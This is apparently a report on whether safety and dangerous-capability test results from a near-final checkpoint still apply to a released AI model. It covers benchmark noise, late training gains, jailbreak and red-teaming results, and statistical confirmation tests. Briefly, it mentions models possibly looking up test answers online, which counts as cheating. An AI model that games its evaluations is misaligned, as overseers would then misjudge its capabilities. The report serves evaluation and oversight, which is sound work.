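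| Benchmark | Variation, smallest model | Variation, 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.0% | 4.0% |
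| Minerva MATH 500 (a shorter version) | 53.9% | 8.9% |

These are percentages of the score, so for a large model that scores 50 on each test, 3.7% on HumanEval is just under two points, 8.9% on the shorter mathematics test is about four and a half, and the spread on TriviaQA is a tenth of a point. A three-point gap between a tested checkpoint and the release would therefore mean very little on some tests and a lot on others. Some of the spread may also be real progress, since the 30 checkpoints cover about 29,000 steps of training.

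A longer test usually helps, but the quality of the questions matters too. Heineman and colleagues used an AI model to write a benchmark of more than 30,000 questions, and its scores varied more than those on 300 questions from an established science test. They also trained twenty small models that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the data. The benchmarks where these models' final scores differed widely were mostly those where scores jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. A developer can therefore use checkpoints it already has to estimate roughly how much luck affects a whole training run. With 20 checkpoints, the estimate was reliably within 20% of the full figure for 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages, but five checkpoints were far too few for that precision.

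One way to reduce the variation is to measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of whether it gets the answer right. For small models, this made the programming benchmark MBPP about twenty times better at separating real differences from noise. The method needs a known correct answer, so it would suit a virology quiz much better than a hacking test in which many attacks could succeed.

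These results are all from base models. No comparable study covers neighbouring checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that usually comes near the end of training. Ettinger and colleagues measured a different kind of noise in post-trained models by running each test three times on the same 14 models. The typical standard deviation was 0.2 points on MMLU, 0.9 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and 1.5 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

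### Late changes to the base model

Some of the largest changes come near the end of base-model training, in stages that use only a small share of the data. OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The developers then did two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each, rich in mathematics, code and reasoning, and merged the resulting models. The average mathematics score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 and the average code score from 29.8 to 39.7, while the score on multiple-choice science and technology questions rose only from 72.3 to 75.6. The merged model also scored higher in mathematics than the models from the two separate runs, which scored 66.8 and 65.4.

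The next stage taught the model to handle longer texts but lowered its mathematics score by 8.3 points. The last stage of Instella-MoE's base training had the opposite effect. The model's GSM8K score rose from 62.8 to 81.5 and its score on a harder version of HumanEval rose from 55.0 to 65.7, but its MMLU score fell by about a point and it got somewhat worse at using long texts. Liu and colleagues considered this an acceptable trade for a general-purpose model.

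When a developer argues that old results still apply because two versions share a base model, the shared model must be the finished base model. A checkpoint from the end of pre-training can score 20 points lower in mathematics than the finished model.

### Gains and losses in post-training

The table gives the points gained or lost at each step after the first round of supervised fine-tuning. IFEval measures instruction following throughout, and MMLU measures knowledge. The coding and mathematics scores come from LiveCodeBench and the AIME competition for OLMo 3 and R1, and from HumanEval and the MATH benchmark for Apertus.

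| Model and step | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think 32B, preference training | +6.1 | +4.5 | −3.3 | −0.1 |
| OLMo 3 Think 32B, reinforcement learning to step 750 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +8.4 | +0.2 |
| OLMo 3 Think 32B, reinforcement learning to step 2,300 | −0.2 | +5.6 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first reinforcement learning | +6.0 | +15.0 | +0.3 | +2.1 |
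| DeepSeek-R1, second fine-tuning | +1.1 | +4.1 | +6.1 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, second reinforcement learning | +1.3 | +1.7 | +5.2 | −0.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, reinforcement learning | +2.2 | +7.8 | +7.3 | −3.1 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, preference training | −3.2 | +7.0 | −1.0 | +5.2 |

Ignoring direction, the median change is 0.6 points for knowledge, 1.9 for coding and about 5 for both mathematics and instruction following.

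The third row comes closest to testing one checkpoint and releasing another. The Allen Institute released OLMo 3 Think after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run on the same data and released the result as OLMo 3.1. Using the first version's scores for the second would have been about right on coding and knowledge but far too low on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, where the score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The combined safety score also rose, from 68.8 to 83.6, although Ettinger and colleagues describe most of the benchmarks they don't single out as largely unchanged. The researchers stopped the run at 2,300 steps because they ran out of computing power, and the model was still improving.

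Changes like these can also happen quickly. The entire post-training of the first OLMo 3 Think took about nine days, so a checkpoint ten days old would have predated it.

R1's practical programming improved more than the coding column shows. Guo and colleagues call the last stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal, which fits the two tests in the table. But in the same stage, R1's score rose from 44.8% to 53.3% on Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, and from 45.6% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the software test on which o1 improved. Over all three steps, its Aider-Polyglot score rose from 6.7% to 53.3%, while its LiveCodeBench score rose only 8.4 points.

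Tool-use scores also changed late in training. Preference training raised the two Apertus models' scores on a function-calling test by about 13 points each. A further round of training to follow the project's charter of values then lowered the smaller model's score by almost five points.

Knowledge scores can change too, without the model necessarily learning any facts. Apertus gained 5.2 points on MMLU from preference training, which is an unlikely way to learn exam material. With the same weights, the smaller Apertus model scored 70.5% on MMLU when it answered directly and 74.5% when it reasoned first, though the larger model gained only 0.6 points from reasoning first.

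The first intermediate checkpoint of DeepSeek's R1 scored 17.8% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the finished model scored 30.1%. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero from the same base model, using only reinforcement learning, and it scored 30.3%. The base model therefore probably already contained the facts, and the first round of fine-tuning probably made R1 worse at producing them. A tester who examined only that first checkpoint would have underestimated the finished model's score by about 12 points.

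Training steps with the same name can have different effects. When Liu and colleagues first tried preference training on Instella-MoE, its accuracy fell below that of the fine-tuned version. The same recipe had not caused this problem in a more conventional model. Most of Instella-MoE's layers have 64 specialised components, called experts, and send each token to only six of them. A mechanism for spreading work evenly among the experts was still running during preference training, and it changed the first-choice expert for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism off, the first-choice expert changed for 5% of tokens, and the model kept its reasoning ability.

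Reinforcement learning on instruction following then made Instella-MoE worse at mathematics and reasoning. The developers kept that version only as a teacher. They went back to the checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate the teacher on instruction following and the original checkpoint on everything else. A tester who had picked the teacher as the latest version would therefore have examined a model that the released one does not descend from.

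### Dangerous knowledge and hacking skill

Few published runs include a test of dangerous knowledge at each stage, and hacking scores from successive checkpoints of one run are even rarer. Apertus is the best exception. Xu and colleagues tested it on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to what someone would need for a weapon or a cyberattack. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but one with a high score may still be unable to turn that knowledge into a working plan.

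During post-training, the smaller Apertus model's WMDP score stayed between 50.7% and 53.4%, and the larger model's stayed between 54.6% and 56.9%. Their base models had scored 53.2% and 55.9%, but Xu and colleagues report those results in a separate set of tests, so differences of a point or two may come from the test set-up. Over the same stages, the smaller model's score on ToxiGen, where higher means less toxic, rose from 53.8% to 81.7%.

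Even a lot of extra pre-training had little effect on WMDP scores. The developers built the smaller Apertus 1.5 by training its predecessor on another four trillion tokens of text, images and audio. This raised the base model's HumanEval score by 33 points and its WMDP score by three. This is only one family of models, and neither version is especially strong on WMDP compared with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which scored 70%. Still, the result suggests that an older checkpoint is a fair substitute in a quiz on dangerous facts, as long as both versions come from the same finished base model and neither refuses to answer.

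Most of the evidence on hacking comes from models that developers trained for security work. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares two checkpoints of a small model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on CTIBench-RCM by 5.8 points to 75.3% and lowered its score on HumanEval, a coding test, by 2.4 points. CTIBench-RCM tests whether a model can identify the type of weakness behind a software flaw, which is closer to a defender's analysis than to an attack.

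*Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares related models on hacking challenges of the kind OpenAI gave o1. Some of these models share a starting point and differ only in later training. Extra coding training made some much worse at hacking and others clearly better, depending on whether the examples taught the kind of reasoning the challenges require. A developer can't assume that late coding training will leave hacking skill unchanged, or even predict whether it will improve or decline.

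Two deliberate attempts to improve a model's hacking skill had very different results. *CyberFactory* (2026) trained a Qwen 3.5 model on real software vulnerabilities. Its success rate on CyberGym, where the model must trigger known flaws in real programs, rose from 29.6% to 58.1% with a one-hour limit. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave its open-weight model gpt-oss extra training in cyberattacks, but its performance improved little. Most of the remaining failures involved general agent skills, in which gpt-oss had already been trained extensively.

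The models' starting points may explain much of the difference. A model that already works well as an agent may gain little from brief training on hacking, while a weaker agent can improve a lot. The gpt-oss result also fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 improved at hacking because of better tool use. In biology, most of the improvement in gpt-oss came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, which fits the small changes in Apertus's WMDP scores.

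### Why some abilities move late

Most of a model's factual knowledge is in place by the end of base training, because later stages use too little text to add much. Mathematics and coding ability can still jump in the last few per cent of base training and keep improving afterwards. Instruction following, tool use, refusals and editing of real code can change a lot up to the last step. Results on long tests of autonomous hacking depend on several of these at once.

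Developers aim late training at whatever their tests show to be weak. For Instella-MoE, Liu and colleagues had an AI model analyse the mistakes of a partly trained version, then used the analysis to choose 512,000 further training examples. Training on these examples raised scores more than training on randomly picked ones, by 4.8 points on IFEval and 3.6 on the 2025 AIME, but only 1.1 on MMLU. A low score on an early checkpoint may therefore be the score most likely to be out of date by release, at least if customers care about the skill.

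Choosing between checkpoints by their benchmark scores also inflates the gains that developers publish. Xu and colleagues set aside six benchmarks that they never used for this choice. Over post-training, the larger Apertus model gained an average of 9.0 points on the benchmarks that guided its development and 3.2 on the six set aside. The smaller model gained 7.7 and 3.5. The two sets cover different skills, so the comparison is rough. But if a developer never trains towards its dangerous capability tests, late gains on them may well be smaller than those in the table.

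### Applying the results to frontier models

Most of these models are far smaller than the ones leading companies worry about. Instella-MoE uses 2.8 billion parameters for each token, the largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion in total, and the largest Apertus model has 70 billion in total. R1 has 671 billion but dates from January 2025. Larger models had steadier scores on most benchmarks in Heineman and colleagues' study, so noise may be less of a problem for frontier models.

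Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. A company that trains its models heavily on long computer tasks should expect larger late changes in the skills that matter for cyberattacks. None of the four runs has stage-by-stage scores for a task that takes hours, and nearly all their tests use harmless tasks.

The training recipes also differ too much for the table to show a typical late gain. OLMo 3 ended with reinforcement learning and the larger Apertus model with preference training, and the two steps affected different abilities. Most rows compare the ends of whole stages, which are usually further apart than a near-final checkpoint and the released model. Frontier AI companies could follow DeepSeek's example and publish scores for each stage without releasing the intermediate weights.

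## Deciding whether a late change makes a different model

When training continues after the dangerous capability tests, the developer needs to know whether it is releasing the weights it tested. It can check this easily by computing a digital fingerprint of each file, because the fingerprints will differ if even one weight has changed. It is much harder to tell whether a change could take the model past a capability threshold.

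A model's weights and its capabilities can change independently. An hour of extra training on tone may alter billions of weights without making the model any more useful to someone building a weapon. New tools or more time to reason may make a model better at hacking even if its weights stay the same. Either kind of change is material if it makes the earlier test results unreliable, though companies and lawmakers have their own definitions of a modified model.

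### Kinds of late change

More reinforcement learning is the late change most likely to affect a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and AI research, because it often trains skills that both require, such as running commands and recovering from mistakes. It can greatly improve instruction following while barely changing knowledge, as it did in OLMo 3.1. A developer can first check what the added training rewarded, since training on computer tasks is a stronger reason to repeat the hacking tests than training on writing style. This check only helps the developer choose which tests to repeat, because the effect of coding training on hacking is hard to predict. To find out whether the model's abilities changed, the developer has to run long hacking and software tasks on the new weights, with the same tools as before and a high token limit.

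Safety training mostly affects what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that after the two models became less resistant to jailbreaks, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. After a change like that, the developer needs new refusal and jailbreak results, but it can usually keep ability scores from a helpful-only version.

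A merged model can do better than any of the models that went into it, even though merging involves no new training. This happened in mathematics when OLMo 3's developers merged two mid-training runs. The developer should therefore run its automated tests on the merged weights, not just on the models that went into them.

Compression is unlikely to give a model a new skill, but it could change whether the model refuses borderline requests, and it makes each attempted attack cheaper. For an attack that works on 10% of attempts, halving the price lets someone who could afford 12 attempts make 24, which raises the chance of at least one success from 72% to 92%. The developer can run the same prompts through both versions to see whether refusals and scores have changed, but it has to work out the effect of the lower price separately.

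A larger reasoning budget doesn't change the model's weights, but it can raise scores on tasks where trying several approaches helps, including hacking and laboratory troubleshooting. The relevant evidence is a score at the highest reasoning setting any user will get. OpenAI went further in one respect with GPT-5, running its preparedness tests at a higher verbosity (how much the model writes) than customers could choose through its developer interface.

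New tools can matter for biology as well as cyberattacks. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent with web browsing got the best score on a test of troubleshooting published laboratory protocols. A developer can measure a tool's effect directly by running the same weights with and without it. However, a model with a browser may look up the answers online, so OpenAI blocked some websites and had staff review every run that a classifier flagged as possible cheating.

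### The same base model

As with o1, OpenAI justified using results from a near-final checkpoint of o3-mini by arguing that it shared a base model with the launched version. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI described the difference between the two as small, incremental improvements in post-training. It kept the near-final checkpoint's results from two persuasion tests with human judges, as well as the risk recommendations based on red teaming that checkpoint. OpenAI said that everything else came from the launched version, although o3-mini's highest software engineering score also came from a non-final checkpoint.

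The argument works best for factual knowledge, which changes little after base training. OpenAI applied it to results from red teaming and persuasion tests, which late training can easily affect. Red teaming results depend on refusals, and training a model to write answers that people prefer could also make it more persuasive. OpenAI probably kept these results because both kinds of test needed people, which made them the slowest to repeat.

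The card contains an indirect check on the red teaming. On 4 January 2025, the security company Gray Swan opened the near-final checkpoint to public attack, so that version was at least 27 days old when o3-mini came out. The average attacker succeeded 3.6% of the time against it and 3.7% against the older o1-mini. On four automated jailbreak tests, the launched o3-mini scored within 0.02 of o1-mini. Both versions of o3-mini were about as easy to jailbreak as o1-mini, which makes a large change between the two versions less likely. OpenAI could have compared them directly by publishing the near-final checkpoint's scores on the same four tests.

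Red teamers had also compared the near-final checkpoint's answers with o1's without knowing which model wrote which. In conversations where they saw at least one unsafe answer, they preferred each model's answers about equally often. This result is weak evidence about the final o3-mini's refusals, because o1's answers didn't change when OpenAI retrained o3-mini.

For persuasion, OpenAI in effect relied more on o3-mini's distance from the next threshold than on the base model. It rated o3-mini Medium, and only a High rating would have stopped the release. Its advisers gave the safety-trained model the same ratings as the version without safety training, so late changes to refusals couldn't have lowered a rating by hiding an ability.

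### A close proxy

OpenAI relied on gpt-5-thinking's safety results for the pro setting, which uses more computing power in parallel. For biology, however, it also tested the pro setting, because parallel computing can raise some scores and the model was already near the High threshold.

A common way to use parallel computing is to have a model write several answers and then choose one. Suppose the model gets a task right with probability *q* on each of *n* independent tries. When at least one try is right, it chooses a right one with probability *s*. Its chance of success is

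*s* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

With *q* at 40% and four tries, at least one answer is right 87% of the time. If the model picks a right answer 90% of the time when there is one, it succeeds on 78% of tasks. If it picks at random, it succeeds on 40%, the same as with a single try. The ordinary score is a poor proxy when the model chooses well, and a developer with a threshold of 50% would be wrong to rely on it.

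Some tests already account for the benefit of multiple attempts. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if GPT-5 succeeded in any of 12 attempts, which is equivalent to always picking the best of the 12. A pro setting that only picks from 12 or fewer similar attempts could not do better, although it might if the attempts shared what they had found. The ordinary setting was therefore a reasonable proxy for the pro setting on the hacking challenges, but it would be a worse one on a biology test that counts only a single answer.

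OpenAI has been less open about some later pro settings. In *the current sota model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) noted that the card for GPT-5.4 covered only the Thinking version, and they found no published safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro. They had earlier run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Pro by accident and noticed a large gain. Without tools, the model scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They considered a catastrophe from GPT-5.4 Pro highly unlikely, largely because of OpenAI's filters.

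A reader answered that Pro was probably just a program around the same weights. The reader thought OpenAI's view was that tests of the underlying model should show it is safe whatever program someone builds around it, including a malicious one. This is a good standard, but a developer meets it only if its testers used programs at least as effective as its own pro setting. Otherwise the developer is selling a stronger system than it tested. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had complained about the missing o3-pro results, arguing that in a system card "the model isn't the only thing that matters".

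When the weights differ too, a version can be a close proxy in one subject and a poor one in another. Before GPT-5's release, SecureBio tested an ordinary version dated 13 July and a helpful-only version dated 26 July. According to OpenAI's card, they scored almost the same in molecular biology (48.0% and 48.2%), but on questions about human pathogens the ordinary version scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. The models rarely or never refused these questions, so refusals can't explain the gap. The helpful-only version would have been the worse proxy for the released model's knowledge of pathogens, although its purpose was to reveal such knowledge.

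### No gain on general benchmarks

A new version can be more dangerous even if it scores no higher on general benchmarks, though a developer may also argue otherwise. For example, without web access, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 55% for gpt-5-thinking. The two did about equally well on hacking challenges, but gpt-5-thinking-mini was better at attacking simulated networks.

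In one of these networks, the model had to gain higher access rights. Without help, the smaller model succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts and the larger one in none, a difference that could easily be luck. With hints, the smaller model succeeded consistently and the larger one only infrequently. The smaller model was also the first that OpenAI had seen complete an attack on an imitation online shop, again with hints. OpenAI thought the larger model probably did worse because it tended to work for a shorter time. A late change that only made a model more persistent could therefore make it more successful at such attacks without changing its exam scores.

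Even within the same field, test scores can move in different directions. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the biology tests for the High threshold, but slightly higher overall on those for the Critical threshold.

The argument is stronger when the benchmark requires the same skills as the dangerous task and the new version does clearly worse on it. A lower score on long computer tasks, with the same tools and running time, is fair evidence that a model has not become better at hacking, but an equal score on school mathematics is not.

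OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, on 26 October 2026 and published its safety information in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum has sections on Terra's refusals, jailbreaks and alignment, which are sensible to examine afresh because one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's. Astra's ability results are not necessarily an upper limit on Terra's, even though Astra is the stronger model overall.

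But Terra sometimes scores slightly higher than Astra, as Schenck (2026) notes in *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that Terra performs on par with Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer tasks, at a tenth of the price per token. Users can therefore make far more attempts at a task with Terra for the same money.

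Whether this matters depends on the threshold. OpenAI had already put Astra at Critical for cyberattacks, its highest level, so Terra could not need a higher rating there. OpenAI could give Terra the same protections without further evidence, but it would need Terra's own hacking scores to justify weaker ones. For AI self-improvement, Astra was below High. Equal scores on computer tasks don't show that Terra is below High too. Terra's own scores on research and software tasks would be the direct evidence. Models released together can fall on different sides of this threshold. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High.

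### Distance from the threshold

A weak argument for keeping an old result may be good enough if the earlier score was very low. One simple rule is to keep the result only if the distance to the threshold is greater than

largest plausible gain + 2 × standard error

If the model that scored 44 against a threshold of 50 took a test with 500 tasks and a standard error of 2.2 points, two standard errors would be 4.4 points. The smaller Apertus model's scores on dangerous knowledge varied by no more than 2.7 points across post-training. Adding 2.7, as the largest plausible gain, to 4.4 means a score on a knowledge quiz would need to be about 7 points below the threshold, so 6 is slightly too little. The largest coding gain from a single late stage in the published runs was 6.1 points, so a coding test would need a distance of 10.5. A score of 38, which is 12 points below the threshold, would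 be low enough for both.

No published run gives a comparable figure for an attack that takes hours. Claude Mythos Preview went from never completing Cooling Tower to completing it in 3 of 10 attempts, so even a score of zero may not be low enough. The rule also doesn't account for poor elicitation. If testers knew the checkpoint used its tools poorly, they should require a greater distance.

A developer can avoid much of this work by treating the model as though it has already crossed the threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 was High in biology, but treated it as High mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI referred readers to the original assessment and kept the same treatment. Carrying over the result this way is sound because the High safeguards were already in place, so further gains could not create a need to add them. It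 wouldn't work for cyberattacks or self-improvement, where GPT-5 was below High and a more capable successor might reach it. Even in biology, the developer has to check that the safeguards work on the new weights and that the model hasn't reached the next threshold.

In the table, a score is "far below" the threshold if it satisfies the rule and "close" otherwise. Long hacking tasks go in the "close" column regardless of the earlier score.

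| Late change | Earlier score far below | Earlier score close | Already treated as above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Keep knowledge results and repeat a few tasks that require the model to act | Repeat all automated tests, including long tasks | Test against the next threshold and recheck refusals |
| More safety training | Keep helpful-only ability results and repeat refusal tests | The same, plus a few ability tests on the new weights | Repeat refusal and jailbreak tests |
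| Merged weights | Repeat short automated tests | Repeat all automated tests | Test against the next threshold and recheck refusals |
| Compressed weights | Compare both versions on a sample of tasks and refusals | Repeat all automated tests and allow for cheaper attempts | Recheck refusals and any filters that read the model's internal activity |
| Larger reasoning budget | Keep results if the tests allowed at least as much work | Repeat at the highest setting users will get | Test against the next threshold at that setting |
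| New tools | Repeat a sample of tasks in which the tool could help | Repeat every such task with the tool | Test against the next threshold and check that filters cover the tool's use |

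## Repeating tests on the final weights

Once a developer has decided which earlier results are in doubt, it can check them with a confirmation run, which repeats a smaller set of tests on the final weights. This is straightforward for an automated test with its own threshold, because the developer can compare the new score with that threshold. It is harder for slow tests such as an uplift study, whose participants never used the final weights. For those, the developer has to use fast tests to show that the model hasn't become much more capable since the study.

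### Setting up the run

The developer first freezes the weights. It finishes all training, merging and compression, records the file's digital fingerprint, and restarts the test run if anything changes later. It also has to choose fast tests on which the models that do better usually do better on the slow tests too.

Two tests on the same subject may rank models differently. OpenAI ran two automated persuasion tests for o3-mini, in which a model tries to talk GPT-4o into making a payment or saying a code word. The o3-mini version without safety training did best on both. But when people judged political messages, they found GPT-4o's more persuasive than o3-mini's. The automated tests would therefore have poorly predicted the results of the human one, which OpenAI ran only on the near-final checkpoint. A developer can check for this problem in advance by comparing older models' scores on both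 kinds of test.

Before seeing any results, the developer sets a margin, the largest increase in the fast test's score that it will accept. The margin should be small enough that the slow test's conclusion would still hold. Suppose that among earlier models, every 10 additional points on a virology quiz went with about 4 more points in a laboratory study, and that the checkpoint scored 6 points below the level in the study that would require stronger safeguards. A 15-point rise on the quiz would correspond to a rise of about 6 points in the study, enough to reach that level. The developer might set the margin at 5 quiz points to allow for errors in the study and in the comparison with earlier models.

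*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified its 5-point margin by noting that the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart. It also repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7 points to see whether the choice mattered. By contrast, in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance.

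The developer then runs both versions on the same tasks, with the same prompts, tools and computing power. If the final model refuses the tasks, the developer needs helpful-only versions of both. Retesting the old checkpoint is also safer than reusing its scores, because identical weights don't always give identical answers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to tiny rounding errors that depend on the hardware, the software and even the other requests in the same batch. It cites a study in which such errors changed reasoning models' accuracy by up to 9%.

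A developer can test whether the comparison works by rehearsing it. Comparing the old checkpoint with itself should show no change, and comparing it with a version the developer knows to be better should show an improvement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that included both checks.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

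Two scores differ significantly if chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Finding no significant difference does not show that two versions are equally capable, because a small test will usually miss a real difference. Suppose two versions take separate sets of 100 tasks and score 40% and 47%. The standard error of the difference is 7 points, so the gap is not significant, but the new version could still be 18 points better. With 100 tasks each, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would miss a real 5-point rise from 40% about 82% of the time.

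A developer that relies on this kind of test is therefore more likely to get a reassuring answer if it tests less. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. In medicine, the company assumes that its new drug is unacceptably worse than the old one and has to show otherwise. For a dangerous capability, "worse" means more capable, so the developer assumes that the final weights score at least 5 points higher than the checkpoint unless the results rule that out. If each version is tested on 100 separate tasks and the checkpoint scores 40%, the final version would pass only if it scored at least 7 points lower, so the developer gains nothing by running a small test.

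The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* requires the whole confidence interval to lie on the acceptable side of the margin, and the company to justify the margin for each case. The agency has drafted a replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

The table applies the same logic to two versions that take the same 500 tasks and get different results on 100 of them. Each limit allows a 5% chance of error, and the margin is 5 points.

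| Solved only by the final version | Solved only by the checkpoint | Rise | Lower and upper limits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 48 | 0.8 points | −2.5 and 4.1 | Release |
| 56 | 44 | 2.4 points | −0.9 and 5.7 | Extend testing |
| 75 | 25 | 10 points | 6.8 and 13.2 | Stop |

In the middle row, the rise is not significant but could still be larger than the margin, so the developer should run more tasks. In the last row, even the lower limit is above 5, so the developer has to repeat the slow tests or add the stronger safeguards before release.

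The developer also needs a rule for extending the test. If it keeps adding tasks until the model passes, it will have more than a 5% chance of passing a version that should fail. If it allows only one extension and accepts a 2.5% chance of error at each stage, the total chance of error stays at or below 5%.

### The gap in o1's scores

The two o1 scores on SWE-bench Verified show how much the design of a comparison matters. The near-final checkpoint scored 40.9% on 500 tasks, and an o1 newer than the 5 December release scored 48% on 477 of them. If these were independent samples with one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference would be

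√(0.409 × 0.591 / 500 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 477) = 0.032

or 3.2 points. The gap is 7.1 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 13. The rise is therefore probably real, but it could be trivial or very large. With a 5-point margin, the right decision would be to extend testing, since the one-sided limits are about 2 and 12.

More attempts per task would narrow the interval. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI gave o1 five tries at each task and averaged the valid ones. Averaging reduces only the luck in individual attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly across the tasks from 0 to 100%. There, *K* attempts per task reduce the variance, which is the square of the standard error, to

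(1 + 2/*K*) / 3

of its value with one attempt. With five attempts that is 47%, which cuts the standard error by about a third.

Comparing the two versions task by task, called pairing, removes much of the luck that both scores share. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on many tests the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, and found that luck between attempts contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of tasks did. Averaging several attempts is therefore especially useful for closely related versions.

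| How the two versions are compared | Standard error | 95% interval for a 7.1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, one attempt per task | 3.2 points | 1 to 13 |
| Separate samples, five attempts | 2.2 points | 3 to 11 |
| Same 477 tasks, one attempt | 2.3 points | 3 to 12 |
| Same 477 tasks, five attempts | 1.1 points | 5 to 9 |

The second row uses Miller's example, the third uses Wang's rule of thumb, and the last also uses the six-to-one ratio. The last row's design would put even the lower one-sided limit just above 5 points, which would change the decision from extending the test to stopping.

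Outsiders can't do the paired calculation, because OpenAI's card doesn't give the result for each task. They also don't know the gap on the 477 shared tasks, which could be about 5 to 10 points, depending on how many of the other 23 tasks the near-final checkpoint solved.

The confidence intervals in OpenAI's o3-mini system card reflect only random variation between attempts at the same problem. OpenAI warns that this can understate the uncertainty for very small tests. Wang's result suggests that this limitation matters less when the two versions are closely related.

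### How many tasks a run needs

The number of tasks depends on the margin and on two kinds of mistake. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a version that has risen by exactly the margin, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that hasn't changed. (Statisticians call the second figure the test's power.) The number of tasks is then

*n* = 6.18 × *v* / *m*²

where *m* is the margin, with 5 points written as 0.05. If each version takes its own tasks, *v* is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. If both take the same tasks, *v* is the share of tasks on which their results differ. The table is for a score near 40%.

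| Margin | Separate tasks, number per version | Same tasks, 20% of results differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 300 | about 125 |
| 5 points | about 1,190 | about 500 |
| 3 points | about 3,300 | about 1,370 |

Singh uses the same formula to plan tests that must rule out both a fall and a rise. The formula overstates the power of those tests, which is only about 60%, because the result has to clear two margins. The 80% figure is correct for a one-sided test like this one.

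The developer should check the assumed 20% on its own checkpoints. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, the typical figure was 12%, but a quarter had more than 22%. Wang's rule of thumb gives about 24% for a score of 40%, which would raise the number of tasks needed for a 5-point margin from 500 to about 590.

These numbers also apply only if the model hasn't improved at all. A developer might accept a true rise of 2 points, but a 5-point margin would then leave only 3 points to spare, so the developer would need the numbers in the last row. With 500 shared tasks, a version whose true score had risen by 2 points would pass only about 44% of the time.

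A developer that requires a pass on several tests will also see more false alarms. If five independent tests each have 80% power, an unchanged model would pass all five only 33% of the time. At 95% power, which would take about 870 shared tasks per test, that chance would rise to 77%.

Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Miller describes a reading test with many questions about the same passage, where the correct standard error was three times the simple estimate. Making up for that would take nine times as many questions. A hacking test with 20 tasks on each of 25 networks could have the same weakness, since a version that learns how one network works may solve all 20 of its tasks.

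Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out tasks on which two versions are unlikely to differ, because these lengthen the test without helping the comparison. They cut one benchmark almost in half this way and kept most of the tasks whose results changed. But they were looking for models that had got worse. A developer looking for new dangerous abilities should keep the hardest tasks, even if the old checkpoint failed all of them, because a new ability would show up there.

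Running 500 tasks is impractical for long hacking tests. If two versions each completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the true success rate could still have risen by about 34 percentage points. A developer can get more information from each attempt by counting the steps completed. If no earlier version completed the attack, the developer should treat a single success as a reason to stop.

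Testing refusals takes fewer trials when the final weights almost never comply. If the model refuses all of 60 independently chosen harmful requests, the developer can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 5% of similar requests. The developer learns little from this about how the model responds to people who know how to get around refusals.

### Tests that need people

Human studies rarely fit between the end of training and the release. Even a small study, in which seven biology experts used o3-mini to answer questions about biological threats, ran over a week. An uplift study repeated with fewer people can miss a large difference between the checkpoint and the final weights. If 30 people used the old checkpoint, ten use the final weights, and half of each group succeed, the true success rate could still be 30 points higher with the final weights.

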